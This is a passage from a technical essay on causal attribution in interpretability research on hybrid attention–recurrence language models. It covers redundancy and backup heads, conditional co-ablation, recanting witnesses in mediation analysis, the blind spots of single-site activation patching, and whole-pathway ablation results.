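The third option is to leave the interaction, $I$, as a separate term. The total effect is then the sum of the two restoration effects and $I$.

| Method | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore attention first | attention 1, recurrence 0 | attention 0, recurrence 1 | ½ each |
| Restore recurrence first | attention 0, recurrence 1 | attention 1, recurrence 0 | ½ each |
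| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each | ½ each |
| Separate interaction | 1 each, $I = -1$ | 0 each, $I = +1$ | ½ each, $I = 0$ |

The order-dependent method gives one pathway more credit than the other even in a completely symmetric case, and which pathway gets more depends on the order. Shapley values give the two pathways equal credit in that case and always add up to the total effect, but they are the same in all three columns. Knowing only that attention's share is one half therefore isn't enough to tell whether deleting attention would remove all, half or none of the effect.

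Keeping the interaction separate preserves that information, provided the report states which effects it lists. If it lists removal effects instead, the OR case becomes 0 and 0 with 1 left over, the same as the AND case in the table. For two pathways, it seems best to publish all four outputs, since anyone can compute the rest from them. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, so some kind of summary becomes unavoidable.

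The four outputs would be the same whether recurrence supplied "garden" on every run or only after attention had failed. The Shapley value would give recurrence half the credit in both cases, even though in the second it would contribute nothing to ordinary runs.

### Two rocks and a bottle

This problem also arises in the philosophy of causation. On David Lewis's counterfactual account, an event depends causally on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened otherwise. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal work on neural networks relies on this account, and uses an example from philosopher Ned Hall to show where it fails. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither rock caused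 the break.

In overdetermination, several causes operate and each is sufficient for the effect. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. As in overdetermination, removing Suzy's throw would not save the bottle, but here only her rock caused the break.

In a hybrid, overdetermination would mean that attention and recurrence both supply "garden" on an ordinary run and that either one is enough for later layers. Preemption would mean that recurrence supplies it only when attention has not. One can distinguish the two cases by removing attention while clamping recurrence to its output from the ordinary run. The model will still produce "garden" if recurrence was already supplying it, but not if recurrence supplies it only after attention is removed, because clamping prevents that change.

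Only layers that come after an ablated layer can compensate for it. In a sequential hybrid, the recurrent layers above an ablated attention layer can therefore do so. Within a parallel block, neither mixer can compensate for the other, but later blocks can.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of several examples of preemption in language models but no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. Components with similar effects usually add to each other, so removing one still has a measurable effect. Mueller also expects preemption to be easier to find, because one can ablate the active component, notice its effect, and then look for components that become important. This works only if the backup is imperfect, because if it compensated fully, ablating the active component would have no visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda say that backups tend to be imperfect, and cite a study in which later components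 made up for about 70% of what an ablation removed, leaving about 30% to observe.

Mueller considers defining causation instead as the transfer of some conserved quantity. In a recurrent model, that quantity might relate to the state, and researchers would then study which components write to the state and erase from it. The equivalent quantity in a transformer is less clear. Mueller keeps the counterfactual account because experimenters can set any value inside a network, and recommends combining removal of a component with injection of its activity where it is normally absent.

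### How redundancy misleads an automatic search

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces a given behavior. Many search programs remove one connection at a time and leave it out if the output barely changes. In the OR case, a search that starts with attention leaves it out because the output doesn't change, then keeps recurrence because removing that too makes the answer wrong. The resulting circuit is purely recurrent. A search that starts with recurrence produces a circuit made only of attention. Both circuits reproduce the model's answers, so checking their accuracy doesn't reveal that the other pathway would also have worked.

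Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* which search methods fail on which kind of connection. Removal and restoration both find every branch of a sum. Removal also finds every branch of an AND but at most part of an OR, while restoration does the reverse. Methods that estimate removal effects from gradients miss the OR branches completely, because the gradient is flat where either branch suffices.

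Chen and colleagues then ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small and sorted the connections by which search had found them. As expected, removing one connection of a supposed OR had little effect. The OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, while the AND connections usually came from components with different functions. The sorting is only approximate, because some sums are mislabeled as ANDs or ORs if one search keeps more connections than the other, so they made both searches keep about the same number.

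### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

The best-studied case of redundancy in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, a transformer with 144 attention heads and no recurrence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They traced the behavior to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name into the output. Two others, the negative name movers, lower the name's score.

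When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads took over the copying. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and listed eight. This kind of compensation for an ablated component is known as self-repair.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. In the intact model, "Mary" leads "John" by 2.57 logits. Removing all three name movers lowers that lead by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

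Single heads show the same pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that restoring one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, raises the logit difference by 2.575, while removing it lowers the difference by only 0.294. The interaction is −2.281, close to that of a perfect OR between this head and the rest of the network. The head ranks first among all 144 by restoration and twelfth by removal.

However, not every head listed as a backup stands in for the name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four matter about equally whether or not the name movers are present. Other backups do change when the name movers are ablated. For example, the effect of removing head 2 in layer 10 grows from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 2 in layer 11 hurts performance by 0.36 in the intact model but helps by 0.24 after the ablation.

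The effect of ablating a larger group of heads can also reverse, depending on what else has been ablated. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already gone. As a result, ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference less (by 3.68) than ablating only the 26 in the circuit (by 4.75). Treating what remains after an ablation as a smaller copy of the original model would therefore be a mistake.

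This evidence only concerns attention heads replacing other attention heads. It shows that removal tests can miss a component's role in a trained network, but not how often recurrence replaces attention or attention replaces recurrence.

### Conditional co-ablation

If removing one component can reveal another, a search can make use of that. Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The experimenter starts with a set $S$ of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers, and scores every other component $u$ by how much its effect grows when $S$ is gone:

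$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta_{u \mid S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ after $S$ has been ablated. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so a shift in a likely token counts for more. Each candidate needs one ablation with $S$ present and one with $S$ absent, in addition to two reference runs shared by all candidates.

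Gong and colleagues justify the second ablation with a proof that information from the intact model can be insufficient. Let $q$ be 1 if the primary set is present and 0 otherwise, let $b$ be the activity of a backup, and let $n$ be the activity of an irrelevant component. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1 - q)\,b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the direction that favors the right answer. In the intact model, $q = 1$ and the term with $b$ vanishes. Changing $b$ does nothing, and neither does changing $n$, which isn't in the formula at all. If both have an activity of 1, then their activities, their gradients and the effects of ablating them are identical, so no score built from those quantities can rank the backup higher. Once $q = 0$, the answer depends entirely on $b$.

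For values of 0 and 1, the bracket is the OR from before, and swapping $q$ and $b$ leaves it unchanged. The proof therefore covers overdetermination as well as preemption. The formula doesn't distinguish a primary component from a backup, so that distinction comes only from which one the experimenter removed first. In a hybrid, the same measurement could make either attention or recurrence look like the other's backup.

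A second result connects the method to interactions. The growth in a candidate's effect is the sum of every interaction between the candidate and some part of $S$:

$$\delta_{u \mid S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I_{T \cup \{u\}}$$

With three name movers there are seven terms. Three combine the candidate with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. Gong and colleagues measure losses instead of outputs, so redundancy between two components has a positive sign here. CoAx obtains the sum without measuring each term separately, which saves many runs, but terms of opposite sign can cancel.

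To test the method, they ranked the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small and checked where the eight documented backups appeared in the ranking. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a head chosen randomly from the others.

| Method or control | AUC |
|---|---|
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
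| Best score from the intact model alone | 0.665 |
| CoAx after removing the wrong three heads | about 0.40 |

The last row shows the most informative control. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups, so general damage to the model cannot explain the result.

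The comparison somewhat favors CoAx because Wang and colleagues found the backup heads with a procedure much like it, removing the name movers and seeing what changed. A score modeled on their procedure reaches 0.971. Freezing heads offers more independent evidence. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the top eight CoAx heads at their intact outputs, and the lead of "Mary" fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average.

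The results are weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, CoAx scores agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the attention heads that CoAx picked always completed a circuit better than random heads. In five of the eight, they also beat a stronger control, the model's next-best heads of the same type.

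### Recruited backups or released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a model can compensate for an ablation without a backup component switching on. On their account, some later components already counteract the signal in the intact model. When an ablation removes the signal, these components counteract less, and the output recovers some of what it lost.

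To test this, they vary an upstream signal gradually. A dose $\lambda$ of +1 leaves the signal as it is, −1 replaces it with the signal from a matched prompt that has the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measure how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer at each dose, and fit a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. When Google's Gemma-2-9B judges whether statements are true, one of its neurons has an intercept of −0.332 for true statements and a slope of −0.727. At full signal the neuron contributes −1.06, which works against the correct verdict. Removing the signal (dose 0) raises the output by 0.73, but the neuron's contribution is still negative, at −0.33. It becomes positive only if the dose goes far enough below 0, toward the opposite signal.

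Of 81 components in four language models, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small by varying the signal from two of the three name movers. Of the ten later heads they could test, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.886, was for a negative name mover, a head known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The steepest slope for a backup head was −0.127.

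The negative name mover fits the account well, but a negative slope alone is weak evidence of opposition. A head with an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of −0.2 contributes 0.3 at full signal and 0.5 at dose 0. It helps throughout and helps more after the loss, yet the definition counts it as a counterweight. The eight backups that Gong and colleagues report look like this, since their combined direct contribution was positive before the ablation and about three times as large afterwards. The layer-11 head that goes from hurting to helping is closer to what Ahmad and colleagues describe.

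The straight line is also only an approximation. On the four language models, a curve better predicted the responses at doses left out of the fit. The smooth response is evidence against a single threshold at which a component switches on. But the measurements are averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so abrupt switches at different doses in different pairs could also produce a smooth curve.

Freezing a component can't show whether it is a backup or an opponent, because freezing blocks both processes. A frozen backup can't become active, and a frozen opponent keeps counteracting a signal that is no longer there. The sign of the component's contribution before the ablation distinguishes the two. The table gives idealized examples in which removing $A$ harms performance less than its direct contribution to the output or its ability to restore the answer would suggest.

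| What $R$ does | $R$ in the intact run | Cost of removing $A$ | Cost if $R$ stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the answer alongside $A$, and one is enough | supplies the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Supplies the answer only when $A$ fails | contributes nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Cancels half of $A$'s contribution of 2 | contributes −1 | 1 | 2 |

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured both processes in the same network. They ablated the ten most important name-copying heads of GPT-2 XL on the task with Mary and John, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.32 came from suppressing heads that now suppressed less, and 0.51 was the net increase from all other components. The remainder came from the final normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Reduced suppression therefore explains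 part of the repair in this model, but apparently not most of it. The split depends on which heads count as suppressors, because the 0.51 may include suppression by heads outside that group.

The amount of compensation also changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all transformers trained on the same data, after removing 0.5 logits' worth of direct contribution from each. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up for the entire loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38. By contrast, in Zeng and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3.5 hybrids, the larger model recovered from losing three recurrent layers and the smaller one failed. The tasks and ablations differ too much for a direct comparison, but redundancy in a small model is evidently a poor predictor of redundancy in a large one.

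## What interventions can and cannot settle

Path patching measures the effect of a changed word along any chosen route through a network. Statisticians who study people often can't measure the equivalent effect, even with a perfect experiment and unlimited data. This problem arises whenever one mediator affects another, as recurrence affects attention in a hybrid. Access to the network's internals solves this problem, but others remain.

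### The recanting witness

A causal quantity is identified if the available data and interventions fix its value. If two causal models match on everything an experiment can measure but give different values for an effect, the experiment does not identify that effect. Avin and colleagues proved a rule for path-specific effects in graphs without hidden variables, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains it in detail. The data do not identify the effect along a chosen set of paths if the graph contains a recanting witness, which is a variable that the cause affects directly and that lies at the start of both a chosen path and an unchosen one. Otherwise they do, provided that each variable has its own independent source of randomness.

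In the graph where recurrence feeds attention, the effect through attention includes the paths $X \to A \to Y$ and $X \to R \to A \to Y$ but not $X \to R \to Y$. Recurrence must therefore pass the change from "kitchen" to "garden" on to attention while contributing directly to the output as though the word were still "kitchen". A variable in this position is called a recanting witness, after someone who testifies in court and then retracts the testimony.

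The table applies the rule to the earlier numerical example, in which attention's output depends on recurrence and the total effect is 10.

| Paths that carry the change | Effect | Do ordinary data identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to A \to Y$ | 2 | yes |
| Both paths through $R$ | 8 | yes |
| Both paths through $A$ | 6 | no |
| $X \to R \to Y$ | 4 | no |
| $X \to R \to A \to Y$ | 4 | no |

Either mediator could take the credit for the shared path, but ordinary data only support the split that gives it to recurrence.

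Wu and colleagues describe the problem as a deadlock. Recurrence influences both attention and the output, so an analyst who compares outputs at different values of attention has to adjust for recurrence, or some of recurrence's own influence will be mistaken for attention's. But holding recurrence fixed also blocks the path $X \to R \to A \to Y$, which is part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

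The shared path can reverse the sign of the result. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether prenatal care prevents premature births by reducing preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Earlier analyses, which relied on extra assumptions, estimated that care acting through preeclampsia made premature birth more likely. One explanation is that care also persuades some women to stop smoking, and withdrawal symptoms then worsen preeclampsia. Smoking is the recanting witness here. Bai and colleagues instead estimate the effect along the path through preeclampsia that avoids smoking, which corresponds to $X \to A \to Y$ in the hybrid.

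### Two populations with identical data

In a hypothetical drug trial, half the patients in each group get a headache ($R$), and patients take a painkiller ($A$) if and only if they have a headache. Patients recover ($Y = 1$) if they have a headache and take a painkiller, or if they have no headache and take no painkiller, so everyone in the trial recovers. The data include no patients who had a headache but took no painkiller, or who took a painkiller without having a headache.

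These results fit two different populations. In one, the same people get headaches with or without the drug. In the other, the drug cures everyone who would have had a headache and gives one to everyone else. Suppose patients had the headaches they would have without the drug but took painkillers as they would with it. Everyone in the first population would still recover, and nobody in the second would. The effect through painkillers is therefore 0 in the first population and −1 in the second.

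In general, if the sources of randomness are independent, the average outcome in this mixed situation is

$$\sum_{a,\,r,\,r^*} E[Y \mid a, r^*]\; p(a \mid x, r)\; P\big(R(x) = r,\; R(x^*) = r^*\big)$$

Trials can estimate the first two factors. The last one is the share of patients who would have headache status $r$ with the drug and $r^*$ without it. No trial can measure it, because nobody is both treated and untreated at the same time.

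A cross-world assumption is a claim about how values from two incompatible situations are related. Even the simpler graph, without an arrow from $R$ to $A$, needs one. Analysts usually assume there that a person's outcome at a given mediator value in one situation is independent of the value the mediator would take in the other. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study design can check this. When recurrence feeds attention, the assumption also usually fails, because $R$ influences the outcome in one situation and attention in the other. Both drug populations have independent sources of randomness, so assuming such independence doesn't distinguish them.

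Removing the nesting from the formula doesn't help either. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) proves that any nested counterfactual can be rewritten without nesting, but the resulting expression can still combine values from incompatible situations.

### Random draws as a substitute

Statisticians often estimate a different quantity that the data do identify. The interventional indirect effect is defined by assigning each person a mediator value drawn at random from one of the treatment groups, instead of the value that person would have had. It depends on the mediator only through its distribution in each group, so estimating it doesn't require knowing how one person's two values are related. In the drug example, a randomly drawn painkiller decision matches the patient's headache half the time, whichever group it comes from, so the interventional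 effect is 0 in both populations. The natural effect is also 0 in the first population, but not in the second.

A recent version applies the random draw to the witness. One branch uses the witness's own value, and the other uses a "recanting twin", a value drawn from people with the same treatment and background. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting effects with the natural ones. In a linear outcome model, the two are equal if the witness and the later mediator do not interact. They also have the same sign if a path changes the outcome in the same direction for everyone.

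Without those conditions, the twin effect and the natural effect can differ a lot. Le and colleagues simulated 320 settings with nonlinear models in which a path could help some people and harm others. Across four scenarios, the two effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. These rates depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values with and without treatment, which the data cannot provide.

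Replacing a layer's output with its output on an unrelated text is a similar kind of random draw. In a network, though, the experimenter could choose instead to use the layer's output on the other version of the same story.

### Running the same prompt twice

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component of a transformer, because anything an earlier layer writes both enters the component and goes around it. If researchers could only vary the prompt and record what happened, they could not separate the effects of these two paths, just as statisticians cannot.

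The experimenter can run both stories through the same network and record $R(x)$ and $R(x^*)$. These recorded pairs make up the joint distribution that no trial can estimate. Path patching uses the recorded values, so it needs no cross-world assumption.

The intervention has to happen inside the network. Changing the words in the story that act through attention, while leaving those that act through recurrence, may not separate the two pathways. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* shows that this kind of split can fail when both parts of the cause affect the same variable, because that variable is still a recanting witness. Recurrence reads the whole story, so it would respond to both parts.

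Computing an effect exactly does not justify every claim based on it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten interpretability papers that make causal claims and found none with a section on identification assumptions. The papers tended to support their causal claims by reporting that a circuit reproduced the model's behavior or that ablating it impaired that behavior. Two human coders found a similar pattern in an audit of 30 papers. Lin and Liu object that this kind of validation does not establish identification.

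Validation on artificial networks has a related weakness. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass in 129 such networks and found that it was practically zero everywhere in 99 of them. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail on a trained language model.

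### States the model never produces

A nested counterfactual puts the network into a state that normally doesn't occur. If attention's output comes from the garden story and recurrence's from the kitchen story, later layers receive two conflicting locations. The resulting logit difference shows what those layers compute from that mixture. It is informative about ordinary runs only if the layers process the mixture roughly as they process familiar inputs. They might instead treat the conflict as an error, or activate a backup that was inactive in both original runs.

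Small changes to a component's output are safer because they produce less interaction with the rest of the network. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six attention heads in steps from their values on one prompt to their values on another, and each head's interaction with the rest of the network grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Mean ablation has another problem, which is that the average of a component's outputs over many prompts is usually not an output it would produce on any of them.

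### Variables too coarse to split

In Qwen3.5-4B, $R$ is everything that 24 recurrent layers add to the residual stream at every token, although the causal graph shows it as a single quantity. Replacing $R$ changes the information about Alice's location and the ball's owner, along with whatever else those layers contribute, such as grammar or position. Path patching can't show which part of $R$ mattered unless the experimenter can change that part separately.

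Drug trials have the same difficulty. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a placebo-controlled trial as an attempt to separate a drug's chemical action from the patient's belief that they are being treated. The separation fails if side effects reveal who received the real drug, so some trials use active placebos that imitate the side effects.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, ran into this problem in Mamba-2, whose layers divide their state among many heads. Two of their interventions act at different points in a head, but they gave identical results in every test because both shut off the head's entire output. The experiments show that the output matters, but identifying which step inside the head is responsible would require an intervention that changes the gate without silencing the head.

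### Mechanisms that agree on every tested state

Even with the right variables, an experiment can only rule out mechanisms that predict an output different from the one observed in some state it tested. Most patching studies change one component at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) identifies which mechanisms such studies cannot distinguish from one another.

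They consider an upstream component with output $a$ that feeds a downstream component with output $b$. In a hybrid, $a$ could be recurrence and $b$ attention. Assume that the connection is a straight line, $b = ma + c$, and that the upstream output is $a_0$ on an unmodified run. Patching the upstream component lets the downstream one recompute, so every resulting state satisfies $b - ma - c = 0$. Patching the downstream component leaves the upstream one alone, so every resulting state satisfies $a - a_0 = 0$. The product

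$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is therefore zero in every state that single-site patching can reach. Adding any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism leaves all the predictions for those states unchanged. Kadu and colleagues call the set of all such undetectable differences the blind space of the experiment.

In the earlier garden story, recurrence adds 2 and attention adds 1 plus whatever recurrence adds, so $a_0 = 2$, $m = 1$ and $c = 1$. One hypothesis is that the logit difference is $a + b$. A rival hypothesis is that it also includes the product term.

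| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Sum | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero recurrence, let attention recompute | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero attention | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero recurrence, clamp attention | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Ablating recurrence and attention separately gives the same three results under both hypotheses. Only the last two rows can distinguish the hypotheses.

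The problem gets worse with more components. Suppose the possible mechanisms are all polynomials of degree three or less. With two components, $a$ and $b$, each polynomial has ten coefficients. Single-site patching cannot detect the $ab$, $a^2b$ and $ab^2$ terms, which account for three of the ten dimensions, or 30.0%. For $k$ components on straight-line connections, there are $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients, but single-site patching provides only $1 + 3k$ independent constraints. The undetectable share is 50.0% for three components and 71.4% for five. These are shares of a space of hypotheses, not probabilities that a published explanation is wrong.

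Real connections are rarely linear, and nonlinearity reduces the problem. Kadu and colleagues proved that, in idealized two-component cases, a connection through normalization hides only polynomials of degree five or higher, and a connection through a softmax or a gated linear-attention step hides none. The problem might therefore disappear in trained models.

Kadu and colleagues analyzed 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention outputs. In every run, single-site patching could in principle distinguish all the cubic mechanisms. In practice, the product term was usually so small in the states single-site patching reached that a little noise or a slightly wrong model could hide it. Patching both sites together made the term's mean square more than ten times larger in 171 of the 185 runs, including 38 of the 42 on Qwen3.5-9B. In 180 runs, the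 term's advantage from patching both sites also exceeded that of 95% of randomly chosen polynomials.

The 185 runs share many prompts, and the researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the data. More importantly, the result concerns how detectable an interaction would be if the network had one. This is a reason to patch components jointly, but it is not evidence that single-site studies have reached wrong conclusions.

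### The four-point test

To find out whether an interaction is actually there, Kadu and colleagues propose measuring it directly. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output with the upstream component set to $u$ and the downstream one set to $v$, and let 0 stand for a component's original output (not for zeroing it). The test computes the interaction between the two components, in the same form as $I$ for two memories:

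$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

The sum is zero if changing the upstream component leaves the downstream component's effect the same. With zeroing as the change, the sum is $0 - 3 - 2 + 5 = 0$ for one hypothesis in the table and $2 - (-1) - 2 + 5 = 6$ for its rival. Ordinary single-site patching provides only $Y(0, v)$ and $Y(0, 0)$. Patching the upstream component also changes the downstream one, so measuring $Y(u, 0)$ requires clamping the downstream component.

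Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The upstream components were the S-Inhibition heads, which make the downstream components, the name movers, attend less to the repeated name. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. This figure is a root mean square over 256 combinations of replacement outputs. Some combinations deviated more, and the largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4%.

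They then registered two limits on the size of the interaction and repeated the test on 24 new prompts built from eight sentence templates. The results stayed within both limits for all eight templates. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of the control interactions were too close to rounding error. (It would have been hard to interpret anyway, since the control heads were in much earlier layers.)

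This result supports adding up effects in that circuit, but the test covers only part of what the heads do. It fixes the name mover's output, so it can't detect whether an S-Inhibition head changes that output, which is the S-Inhibition head's main known function. The result also may not hold for attention and recurrence. A large interaction is most likely when two components supply the same answer, as attention and recurrence may, whereas a name mover and an S-Inhibition head do different things.

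A statistical model fitted to single-site data also cannot replace the extra runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to such data and used it to predict the four-point results. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction.

### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang's main experiment raises a different problem, because two largely different sets of heads both seem to pass the usual test for which components matter. Each Mamba-2 head has a gate that controls how strongly a token overwrites the head's state. The gates react strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker at the start of a text. Set 1 contains heads whose gates respond specifically to the start marker, and Set 2 contains the heads that rank highest by activation. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, each set has 254 heads, and the two sets share only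 13.

Ablating either set raised the model's loss on the first eight tokens after the start marker by more than ablating the same number of random heads. The excess was 1.70 nats for set 1 and 2.40 for set 2. (Each additional nat divides the correct token's probability by about 2.7, in the geometric mean.) On that evidence, a researcher who had tried only one selection method could have called whichever set it produced "the circuit".

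The few shared heads may account for the entire effect. To check, Jiang and Zhang excluded them from both sets and ablated the remaining heads. The table gives the excess loss in nats. A negative number means that the ablation did less damage than ablating random heads.

| Model and tokens scored | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 1 without shared heads | Set 2 without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
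| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, at least one set of heads still matters without the shared heads. Jiang and Zhang conclude that selecting heads in one way finds "a circuit, not the circuit". They recommend locating a mechanism by two methods, then ablating the heads on which the methods disagree.

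Ablating the heads in set 1 of the larger model reduced successful retrieval of a fact from a 1,024-token text from 30 of 30 trials to none, while ablating equally many other heads with strong gate activity left retrieval intact. But the gate response that identified the set 1 heads explains little of their effect. Interfering with the input-dependent part of the gate signal changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while shutting off the heads' outputs raised it by 1.49 to 7.32 nats. Both models are pure Mamba-2, so the study doesn't show whether the recurrent layers of a hybrid behave the same way.

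### Ignorance or a fact about the network?

When two explanations fit the same experiments, it may be that only one is correct and the experiments so far don't show which. For example, the two formulas in the ablation table both fit the existing runs but predict different results when both pathways are zeroed, so one more run would rule out at least one of them.

Both explanations may also be true. In an OR, attention is enough to produce the answer, and so is recurrence. These explanations don't conflict, so no further experiment will choose between them, and it would be a mistake to insist that only one pathway is responsible.

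It helps to ask whether competing claims predict different results for any intervention. For Mamba-2, one could claim that set 1 contains all the heads that matter, or that set 2 does. These claims conflict, and the ablations that leave out the shared heads test them. In the smaller model, ablating the heads found only in set 2 does damage, so set 1 is incomplete, while ablating those found only in set 1 does less damage than ablating random heads. In the larger model, the result for the text after the start marker is the opposite: set 2 is incomplete, and ablating the heads found only in set 2 has no detectable effect. Much of the apparent non-uniqueness in these three rows therefore reflected a gap in knowledge, which two extra ablations partly filled. Both sets are clearly incomplete only for line breaks in the larger model.

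Even there, the two sets look more like overlapping samples from a larger group of contributing heads, rather than interchangeable copies of one mechanism. If either set were sufficient alone, ablating the other would have done little damage. Which heads belong to the larger group also depends on the model and the tokens scored. This dependence is a property of the networks, so more data would not remove it.

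Running every combination of ablations would settle such questions for a given prompt and type of ablation, but there are far too many combinations of individual heads to test. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) handles this by patching components in groups, clamping others that might act as backups, and averaging over many choices of which to clamp. Testing every combination for attention and recurrence, each treated as a whole, takes only four runs, although ablating both may damage the model too much for its output to be informative.

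## Removing all attention or all recurrence

A direct way to attribute a behavior in a hybrid is to switch off every attention layer and rerun the model, then do the same with every recurrent layer. Several strong claims about what attention and recurrence do in hybrids rest on such experiments.

### What the drop measures

When the model reads the garden story $x$, removing all attention costs

$$\Delta_A = Y\big(A(x), R(x)\big) - Y\big(0, R_0(x)\big)$$

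where $R_0(x)$ is what the recurrent layers produce once attention no longer feeds them. This is a removal effect under the contact definition, so it includes routes on which attention only prepares something for a later recurrent layer. It also covers everything else attention does. If attention helps the model to recognize that the last sentence is a question, removing it will spoil the answer even if recurrence carried the word "garden" all the way.

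The result of a removal is easier to interpret when the model stays accurate than when it fails. If a model with no attention still answers "garden" after one story and "kitchen" after the other, recurrence must be carrying the difference between the stories. If it answers at chance, recurrence could not carry that difference alone in the damaged network, but it may still have contributed in the intact one.

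| Without attention | Without recurrence | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| no drop | no drop | either pathway is enough, or the answer doesn't depend on the context |
| large drop | no drop | the model needs attention, and recurrence adds little or nothing |
| no drop | large drop | the model needs recurrence, and attention adds little or nothing |
| large drop | large drop | the model needs both, one prepares the other's input, or both removals do general damage |

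An experimenter who removes only one pathway can't tell which row applies, and a zero could mean either redundancy or disuse. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by testing all four combinations. The models are transformers converted into hybrids after training. In each layer, ordinary attention covers the latest 64 tokens, and linear attention, a form of recurrence, covers everything older. The table gives the average accuracy of a converted Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33%.

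| | With recurrence | Without recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 65.48% | 65.56% |
| Without attention | 34.78% | 34.40% |

Removing recurrence does not lower the score. Attention is not compensating for the loss, because recurrence alone beats the model with neither pathway by only 0.38 points. The interaction is −0.46 points, whereas a perfect OR, in which either pathway alone is enough, would give about −31. This model doesn't use its recurrent half on these benchmarks. Many of the questions are short, so recurrence may have little to add to a 64-token window. In a converted Llama3-8B, however, removing recurrence lowered the score by 6.5 points on one benchmark, HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

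### Finding a sentence without attention

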